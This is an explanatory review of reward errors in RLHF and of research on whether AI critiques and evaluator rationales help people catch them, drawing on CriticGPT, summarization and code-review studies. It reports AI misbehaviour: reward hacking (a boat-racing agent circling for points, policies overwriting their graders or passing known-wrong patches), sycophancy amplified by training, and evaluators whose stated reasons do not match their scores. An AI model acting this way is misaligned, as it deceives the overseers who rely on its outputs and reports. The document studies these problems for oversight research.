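# Using evaluator critiques to help people find and fix errors in training rewards

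## How reward signals go wrong and what a written critique adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those judgments into a reward signal, a score for how good the model's output was during training, and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat models.

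The weak point of training with rewards is the score, because a model trained on wrong scores learns whatever behavior they reward. A developer who sees only a number has few clues that something is wrong. One proposed safeguard is to have an AI explain what is wrong with an answer, or why it received its score, so that a person can notice a bad reward and fix it during training.

### The training loop

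Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Third, the model they want to improve, called the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They use a reward model because the last step can run through thousands or millions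 of batches, far more than people could grade.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The comparisons contain no numbers, only choices, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

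Suppose the model gives a neatly laid out but wrong answer a score of 1.5 and a plain, correct one 0.5. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, and neither score has any meaning by itself.

During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person marked the correct answer as better, the penalty is 1.31, and the update narrows or reverses the gap. If the person was in a hurry and chose the other answer for its layout, the penalty is only 0.31, and the update widens the gap slightly.

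Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal outcome of that trade-off in one line:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The trained policy's probability of producing answer $y$ is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. Suppose the starting model gives the neat wrong answer one time in ten and the plain correct one the rest of the time. The wrong answer's share rises to 23% with $\beta$ at 1, 69% at 3, and 94% at 5. The reward model makes the same one-point mistake in each case, so the increase comes entirely from stronger optimization.

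An evaluator is whatever assigns the reward. It can be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests. Each has a known weakness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the expense of human labels, the biases of AI judges (for instance, toward their own outputs or whichever answer comes first), and the narrow range of tasks that a program can check.

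### Three kinds of reward error

A reward error is a reward that does not match what the developers wanted to encourage. The cause may be a single wrong label, a systematic bias in the evaluator, or a fault in the training environment (the task and the code or model that scores attempts at it). These causes have very different effects during optimization.

Wrong labels are common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons (39%) in HH-RLHF, an influential public dataset of human preferences, are noisy. That much noise may not ruin a reward model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels scrambled at random still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better answer higher. The score was 0.757 with half the labels scrambled, and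 it fell to 0.532, close to chance, only when every label was random.

Random errors do little harm because they push in no particular direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic evaluators, quantifies the effect. If a wrong answer passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a right one fails with probability $\rho^-$, the learning signal shrinks by the factor $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With both error rates at 20%, 60% of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. In one experiment the survey covers, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still climbed from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance is not reliable. The *Optimal Transport* paper also argues that real labeling errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts,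 in which case experiments with random flips somewhat overstate how well training tolerates errors. Still, an isolated wrong label gives the policy little to exploit. It may reinforce one bad answer, but the next correct reward on a similar answer pushes the other way.

Evaluator bias skews judgments in the same direction every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the statistical problem with raters who work under stress. If each rater's mood varies independently around a stable judgment, the variations average out over many labels, but no number of labels removes a shift in everyone's judgment caused by working conditions. They propose this shift as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured it in real raters.

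Shapira and colleagues study how a bias shared by raters can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that optimization makes a behavior more frequent exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the behavior is positively correlated with reward (more precisely, with the exponential weight in the formula above). If raters favor agreeable answers, the reward model learns that preference and optimization then amplifies it in the policy. In the researchers' computational experiments, reward gaps favoring agreement were common and caused drift in every configuration considered.

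In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic with a perfect checker, then planted faults in the checker. Random faults slowed training but left the final result about the same. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every attempt earned full reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. Another faulty rule rewarded any answer containing a certain word. With "Certainly" as the word, the policy opened its answers with it and stopped improving at 64% accuracy, where clean training reached 86%. With "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number as the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. These were planted faults in a toy task, but one finding matters a good deal for human review. Total collapse could follow from a rule that produced very few errors at the start, so someone who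 audited a sample of rewards before that run would have found almost nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues explain why a good test score for the reward model gives limited protection. Optimization moves the policy toward answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data and, among those, toward the ones the reward model overrates. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

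Faults in the environment have the longest history. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent's developers assumed that a higher score would mean better racing. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared, and it scored 20% above the human average without finishing the race. Earning high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

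The same thing happens with code. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests even though it was already known to be wrong. In another study, the policy could overwrite the program that graded it, and one small model ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems. The problem also occurs outside experiments. Anthropic has found faulty environments in its own training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that successful cheating during training reinforces the behavior. An exploit can therefore go unused for a long time, but once the policy happens to find it, each success makes the next one more likely. Some leaks stay harmless. In one study, weak coding tests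 inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, apparently because the policy never learned to exploit them.

### Critique and rationale

A score of 1.5 looks the same whether a labeler made a mistake, the reward model overvalues tidy layout, or the answer key is wrong. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that it is hard to tell whether a reward model has learned what people prefer or has learned to rely on superficial features. Researchers can sometimes find out with a special test. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 43% of a policy's gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased its answers, so a large part of the apparent improvement had been in the wording, which the scores alone had not shown.

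Written language could help in two ways, through critiques and through rationales. A critique states what is wrong with an output, and a critic is a model that writes critiques to help a person judge. A rationale gives an evaluator's reasons for its own score. The literature often conflates the two. Despite its title, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) is about rationales. Its reward model writes an assessment of an answer and then predicts the answer's score from that text. An evaluator of this sort is called a generative reward model. Judges often work similarly, and Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that has the judge write a short explanation before its verdict. Ye and colleagues use a separate model to write critiques, but they feed the text to a reward model, and no person needs to read it.

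In the invented example, suppose the question asks for the total cost of a loan, and the neat answer includes a table that applies the annual interest rate every month. A critic that has never seen the scores writes that the table applies the annual rate twelve times a year. The reviewer, who decides whether a reward is right, can check this against the question in a minute. The reviewer can then see that the reward is wrong, because the answer with the mistake outscored the correct one.

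The evaluator's rationale for the same score might be that the first answer is clearer and better organized. This is true but leaves out interest, which suggests to the reviewer that the evaluator didn't consider correctness in this score, and perhaps in thousands of others. A critique locates a fault in one answer, but a rationale can lead the reviewer to the fault's source, which is much more useful when the problem is a bias.

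An evaluator's rationale for its score is also harder to check than a critique. A reader can check a critic's claim about the interest rate against the answer itself. But if the evaluator says it based the score on layout, the answer can't confirm this, because the evaluator could have written a plausible reason that had no effect on the score. Critiques also work with any evaluator. A test suite that returns "pass" gives no rationale, but a critic can still read the submitted code and report that it deletes the failing test and leaves the bug in place.

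### From a comment to a repaired reward

Neither kind of text changes a single weight in the policy. Before it can do any good, the faulty item has to come before a person, the critique or rationale has to raise the real error, the reviewer has to accept it, and the fix has to reach training. A failure at any point leaves the reward as it was, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{repair}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{raised} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{raised}) \times P(\text{applied} \mid \text{accepted})$$

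Suppose a team reviews 5% of 1,000 wrong labels, which is 50. The critic raises the real flaw in 80% of those, the reviewers accept 75% of what it raises, and 90% of the accepted corrections make it into training. That repairs 27 labels. A critic that raised the real flaw every time would bring the total to about 34, while reviewing twice as many labels would bring it to 54. A critic can also describe a flaw that does not exist, and a reviewer who believes it turns a correct reward into a wrong one.

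When errors come from a bias or a broken environment, understanding one case well can lead to a fix for all the others. But someone must first recognize that the case is part of a larger pattern. In OpenAI's "goblin" case, a quirk of wording looked harmless in any one answer, so a reviewer reading answers one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

The right fix also depends on the error. Reversing a wrong label corrects that label but barely changes a biased reward model, which needs many corrected comparisons or retraining. Fixing an environment means repairing its tests or grader, and Gupta and Joshi report encouraging results from such repairs. In one study, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the reward given to wrong code. In another, hardening the graders for software agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

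Timing may be the harder part. In the arithmetic experiments with planted faults, switching to a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Evaluators can also get worse as the answers get better, so a repair based on earlier outputs may miss later errors. One automatic checker caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but 17% of those from strong ones.

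So the proposal depends on the answers to several questions. Do critiques help reviewers find errors they would otherwise miss? When an evaluator gives a reason for its score, did that reason produce the score? Can reviewers tell a sound critique from a persuasive false one? How are the items they see chosen, and how would anyone notice an error that no single item reveals? If an evaluator's reasons improve, does the policy trained on its scores improve too? And can people find and fix an error before the policy learns from it?

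## The case that critiques help people catch errors they would miss

A critique lets a reviewer start by checking whether one specific objection is right, instead of searching the answer for mistakes. In the loan example, a reviewer without a critique would have to recompute the whole table. Supporters of critics argue that checking an objection is usually much easier than searching for mistakes, so a critic can help people judge answers they could not evaluate alone.

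### Checking an objection and finding one

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI make the case for critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They compare evaluating answers to debugging, where confirming a bug is easier than finding it. They worry that a policy trained on hurried human judgments might learn to write answers that look good but contain flaws people tend to overlook. A critic only as capable as the policy could point out those flaws, which matters because a developer training its strongest model has no stronger one to check it with. In their experiments, one model wrote both the answers and the critiques.

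The argument has a compact formal version. Let $V(x,y,c)$ be 1 if a person who reads question $x$, answer $y$ and critique $c$ would recognize that $c$ describes a real flaw, and 0 otherwise. A question has a good answer if

$$\exists y\ \forall c:\quad V(x,y,c)=0$$

In words, there is an answer to which nobody can raise a recognizable objection. An unaided labeler has to search for possible objections and will stop after a few. With a critic, the labeler only has to evaluate $V$ for the critiques shown. Saunders and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computation they require. A model that imitates people can learn only what people can already do. If people judge finished answers instead, a model can learn tasks whose solutions people can check, which corresponds to the class NP. If people only have to judge critiques, a model can learn tasks of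 the form given by the formula above, which is one level above NP. The analogy assumes that people evaluate $V$ reliably, which has to be tested empirically.

The formula also implies that one valid critique proves an answer is flawed, but an answer may still be flawed however many critiques fail, especially if the critic isn't thorough. Critics are therefore better suited to catching rewards that are too high than ones that are too low.

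Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. In their example, reading a long mathematical proof from the start is hard, but one critic has already picked out the steps that matter, and a second critic can examine the first one's claims about them.

Saunders and colleagues list cases where the argument fails. A critic may be unable to put a problem into words, and in the researchers' tests, models seemed able to detect some flaws that they didn't state. On some questions, the objections are as hard to judge as the answer. For example, a plan for dealing with climate change raises complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about climate change.

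### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues ran their main test on topic-based summarization, in which the answer summarizes one aspect of a text. In one example, the question is about the setting of a story, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story takes place in a video game. The researchers fine-tuned their models on human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning.

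Labelers then wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. The passages were fairly long, up to 3,840 tokens (word fragments), and labelers were told to read only as much as they needed. Half worked alone, while the other half also saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, ordered by how helpful the model predicted they would be. These labelers could click on a critique to adopt it and then edit the wording, though they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted.

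Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor errors, often omitted information, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws.

A longer list of complaints could mean only that labelers clicked on whatever the model offered. To check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to notice, and record what the flaw was. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unaided labelers. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error, which is reasonably strong evidence for an experiment of this size. The people who wrote the misleading summaries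 also judged whether each critique was valid, and accepted 71% of those from assisted labelers and 73% of those from unaided ones.

So assistance did not lower the average quality of the critiques labelers submitted, but it increased the number of both valid and invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39, based on the shares above. Whether the extra valid critiques outweigh the extra invalid ones depends on what happens to the invalid ones later.

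Critiques hardly changed how long labelers took. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took 6.3 minutes both without help and with eight critiques. The tasks were fairly easy, as the researchers acknowledge, which left little room for help. But the labelers were also reading selectively, and the critic had learned from critiques by the same pool of labelers. The critiques may therefore have helped partly by reminding people to be as careful as they already knew how to be.

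A less well-known result in the paper's appendix is closer to how reward models learn. Before settling on critique writing, the researchers tried giving labelers critiques while they compared two answers. They treated the combined verdict of five unaided people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that was within the noise. Labelers worked faster with assistance, but detecting effects on accuracy took so much labeling that the researchers dropped this design.

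This weakens the case somewhat. A labeler can find more flaws in a summary and still rank it the same way, particularly if most of the extra flaws are minor and the competing summary has similar ones. A critique changes a pairwise label only when it reveals something serious enough to reverse the choice. The success of the human-written critiques suggests that the model's critiques were not good enough in 2022. Labelers in the paper also rated critiques from people as substantially more helpful than the model's, which fits this explanation.

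### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea with a stronger model and a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT by quoting parts of it and commenting on them. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way.

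Training a critic with human ratings has the same problem, because a person who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique missed it. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. One contractor changed a function that should create several separate lists, making it create several references to the same list, so that editing one would change them all. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to make the bug trickier if the critic caught it every time.

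The contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating each on how complete it was, whether it caught the planted bug, whether it contained trivial complaints or false claims, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained the critic with RLHF on the overall ratings, which meant the critic could learn to exploit errors in its own reward. The planted bugs make this less likely, because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique has to mention. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse in automated tests.

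CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors also preferred its critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on code with planted bugs, and in 63% on code with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python, so they were a fair sample of the people the critic would help. The researchers think some people could do better than the models. They attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

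For the human-critic teams, the researchers pre-filled each contractor's review form with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, change, delete or add to. Contractors commonly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Across their work, contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per item to write a critique, so the review was expensive, and careful by the standards of data labeling.

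Teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mostly helped by filtering CriticGPT's claims. Teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT, but more than contractors working alone.

### Invented bugs

CriticGPT's critiques sometimes included bugs that did not exist. The researchers found that critiques listing more problems were more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include trivial and imaginary ones. This is the usual trade-off between recall (the share of real flaws that are reported) and precision (the share of reported flaws that are real).

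They built a way to adjust the balance without retraining. For each answer, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The human-critic teams did better than the critic alone at any setting of $\lambda$, making fewer false claims at a given level of completeness.

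McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training. Finding out would mean collecting separate training data at each setting, which was too expensive. A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the data. Suppose a share $b$ of $N$ rewards is too high. The critic reports the real flaw in a share $R$ of those cases and invents a serious flaw in a share $F$ of the others. Reviewers accept a share $a_1$ of the true reports and $a_0$ of the false ones. The net number of rewards that review corrects is

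$$N\,[\,b\,R\,a_1-(1-b)\,F\,a_0\,]$$

In an invented example, a critic checks 1,000 rewards, of which 10% are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong rewards ($R$) and 20% of the correct ones ($F$). If reviewers accept 75% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, they fix 60 rewards and spoil 18, a net gain of 42. If only 2% of the rewards are wrong, they fix 12 and spoil about 20, so the team would be better off without the critic. A more cautious critic, with $R$ at 60% and $F$ at 5%, gives a net gain of about 40 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it is almost as good when errors are common and clearly better when they are rare. A team could estimate its real numbers by having experts re-examine a random sample of its rewards.

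### Re-checking "flawless" training data

The CriticGPT paper briefly reports the result most relevant to finding reward errors. CriticGPT critiqued a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first labeler had rated "flawless." Most of the tasks did not involve code, so they were outside CriticGPT's training. When a critique identified a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second labeler gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first labeler had called flawless.

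Of the tests in the two papers, this one is the closest to reward debugging. Its answers and ratings came from a working training pipeline, nobody had planted errors in them, and a person made the final decision on each flagged answer.

But the difference between 24% and 6% mixes the effect of reading critiques with the effect of selecting which answers to review. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second labeler would have marked down without help. The rate among flagged answers would then be 6% divided by 0.25, or 24%, even if the critiques had no effect. If the critic had instead flagged answers at random, the whole difference would come from the critiques. Even then, the critiques could have persuaded some contractors to mark down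 good answers, and the experiment had no independent record of which answers were flawed to check this against. A third group of contractors, reviewing the flagged answers with the critiques hidden, would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of the critiques.

A team that only wants more corrected labels may not need to know which effect produced them, as long as the corrections are right, but the difference matters for deciding what to build. If selection explains most of the result, a model that outputs a suspicion score would do nearly as well as one that writes critiques, and reviewers would have less to read. Review also takes effort, and 76% of the flagged answers did not lead to a substantial downgrade. Starting with the critiques that the researchers' reward model scored highest raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

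Neither OpenAI study measured whether a policy trained on the corrected labels would improve. Saunders and colleagues left that step to future work. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but cautioned that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones of its own.

### Later experiments with people

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports less success. In its experiment, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems, from duplicated code to errors in logic. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review written by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, but they found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether or not they had its help. They also saved no time, since they had to understand each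 comment and check it against the code. The assisted reviews listed more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly of low severity.

ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers should have reported roughly 70% if they had kept those findings, searched as thoroughly as before, and tended to miss problems independently of ChatGPT. But they seem to have searched less, and their comments clustered around the lines ChatGPT had marked. In a third condition, the researchers supplied reviews that covered every planted problem and told the developers that a machine had written them. Developers then usually reported all of the problems.

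This fits the CriticGPT results better than it first appears. In both experiments, people who started from a finished critique found about the same share of problems as the critic. The critiques therefore helped the contractors, who were worse than CriticGPT at finding bugs, but not the developers, who were slightly better than ChatGPT. When the critic is weaker than the person, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing its review only after the person has finished their own.

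Wen and colleagues tested critiques on mathematics and English reading questions that were too hard for most of their 32 annotators, the situation that matters most for overseeing advanced models. In one condition, annotators saw two answers from a Qwen2.5 model. In another, they also saw two critiques that the model had written of those answers. The table gives the percentage of questions that annotators answered correctly.

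| Questions and model | No AI material | AI answers | AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Wen and colleagues emphasize that people who judged the model's output were usually more accurate than the output itself. This is encouraging, but most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by +3.1, +1.6, +7.8 and −3.1 percentage points, which correspond to gains of two, one and five questions and a loss of two, out of 64 questions per test. The average effect is positive but too small to be strong evidence that critiques help.

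*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two related forms of help from a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions in conversation with the model, which got 75% right by itself. The participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, so they saw a case against whichever answer it preferred. In the second, people checked the model's long answers by searching online, and half received guidance from the model on how to do so. Neither form of help gave an overall advantage, but the arguments for both sides did improve accuracy on questions that the model had got wrong, where reviewers most need help.

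The researchers also re-examined data from an earlier experiment with more optimistic results, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that part of the gain probably came from people knowing things the model didn't. This advantage should shrink as models learn more, and it has little to do with people's ability to judge an argument about an unfamiliar subject.

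All of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, so they may understate how much a current critic can help. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own peer reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence.

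GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60% of the time, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, often because they lacked information about a subfield's conventions or lost track of material in long papers. The trade-off that McAleese and colleagues found in short programs therefore persisted with much stronger models and much harder work.

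This is good evidence that newer models can write critiques worth reading. It doesn't show that reviewers make better decisions after reading them, because the scientists rated the criticisms rather than any decisions based on them. The study also found that two AI reviewers raised the same issue more often than two human reviewers did (21% against 3%), so a second AI critic will probably add less than a second person would.

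### Testing critics against known flaws

Researchers plant errors so that they know what a critic should find, but planted errors differ from natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural errors. The natural errors were bound to be easier to spot, though, because a labeler had already caught every one in the test set. AI-written errors can instead be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, uses a language model to insert contradictions into papers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which could give a critic an unintended clue.

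How well critics do also depends on the type of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. A critic can quote an incorrect statement, but it can notice an omission only if it knows what should have been there. In the summarization experiment, critics did well at reporting omissions, probably because the source passage showed them what the summary had left out. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

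A critic may correctly report that an answer is flawed but give the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for testing this. Each contains long solutions or arguments, with notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 worked solutions in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed and revised them |
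| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions, mostly ones that GPT-4 got wrong | GPT-4's own mistakes, assessed by two clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers, and at least two experts checked every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 very difficult science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
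| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put bugs into half of the solutions, and two programmers assessed each one |

The researchers tested models on two tasks: deciding whether a solution was correct or flawed, and identifying the flaw that the experts had marked. On the difficult science questions, GPT-4o recognized flawed solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini but was much worse at saying what was wrong with them. A reviewer who relied on its critiques would often have rejected a bad answer for the wrong reason. Those critiques might be enough to reverse one label, but they would be a poor guide to repairing an evaluator.

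Experts also have trouble with the second task. For about one sentence in five in the surgery arguments, only one of the two clinicians saw a problem. On the medical exam questions, the single clinician tested as a human baseline gave an account of the error that matched the reference only 34% of the time. The clinicians who assessed these answers reported a median of 29 minutes per question, so haste is not an obvious explanation. A critic that disagrees with an expert about a flaw isn't always wrong, and low scores on such tests partly reflect disagreement among experts.

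The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. For each program in Python650, GPT-4 wrote an argument that correctly said whether the code worked, and the programmers found problems in 323 of those 648 arguments. When the researchers asked for the specific fault in flawed arguments like these, the experts' answers matched only 26% of the time, and the models also did poorly. Experts and models both often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was correct.

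## The case that the stated reason may not explain the score

Training uses only the score, but the reviewer reads the rationale. If the rationale doesn't describe what produced the score, the reviewer can find every fault in the rationale without fixing the error in the reward.

A rationale may cite the wrong grounds, such as tidy layout when correctness should decide, or it may cite good grounds that had no effect on the score. Suppose the evaluator in the loan example prefers the wrong answer because it contains a table. A rationale that mentions the table is a poor justification, but it shows the reviewer what the evaluator rewards. If the rationale instead cites the answer's explanation of interest, it hides the problem, and the reviewer might collect new comparisons about explanations, which would leave the preference for tables in place.

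Researchers detect wrong reasons by comparing an evaluator's rationales with the reasons a careful judge would give. This comparison can't show whether a good reason affected the score, so they also have to change something and see whether the score changes.

### Right preference, wrong grounds

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a correct preference whose rationale misses the real grounds. In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice. The other explains that anxiety about public speaking involves the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The evaluator correctly prefers the first answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easy to scan, while the reference rationale cites the answer's empathy. An evaluator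 that actually judged by bullet points would get this pair right but would reward an insensitive list on another prompt.

To measure this, the researchers give each test item a correct preference $l_i$ and a reference rationale. The evaluator produces its own preference $\hat{l}_i$ and rationale. Another model then picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the evaluator's rationale explicitly names them. If it does, $v_i$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Vague remarks, such as that one answer is more detailed, don't count. The rate of spurious correctness is

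$$\text{S-Corr}=\frac{\text{number of items with } \hat{l}_i=l_i \text{ and } v_i=0}{\text{number of items with } \hat{l}_i=l_i}$$

Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the better answer 74.1% of the time on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared answers and wrote down their reasons. Its spurious correctness, which is measured only over those correct choices, was 40.0%, so it was right for the right reason in $74.1\% \times (1-0.400) = 44.5\%$ of all cases. The table gives the same percentages for several evaluators.

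| Evaluator | Correct preference | Spurious correctness | Right for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |

These evaluators score within six points of one another on correct preferences but differ by up to 43 points in the last column. The worst of them, RRM-32B, is a specialized generative reward model, while most of the others are general-purpose models prompted to act as judges.

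One likely cause is that developers usually train generative reward models only on whether the final preference is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it is wrong to expect sound reasons to follow from correct outcomes. A model choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, and more often by relying on a superficial feature that often accompanies quality. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The harm isn't universal, since the same training barely changed the spurious correctness of a smaller model (45.8% before and 44.6% after).

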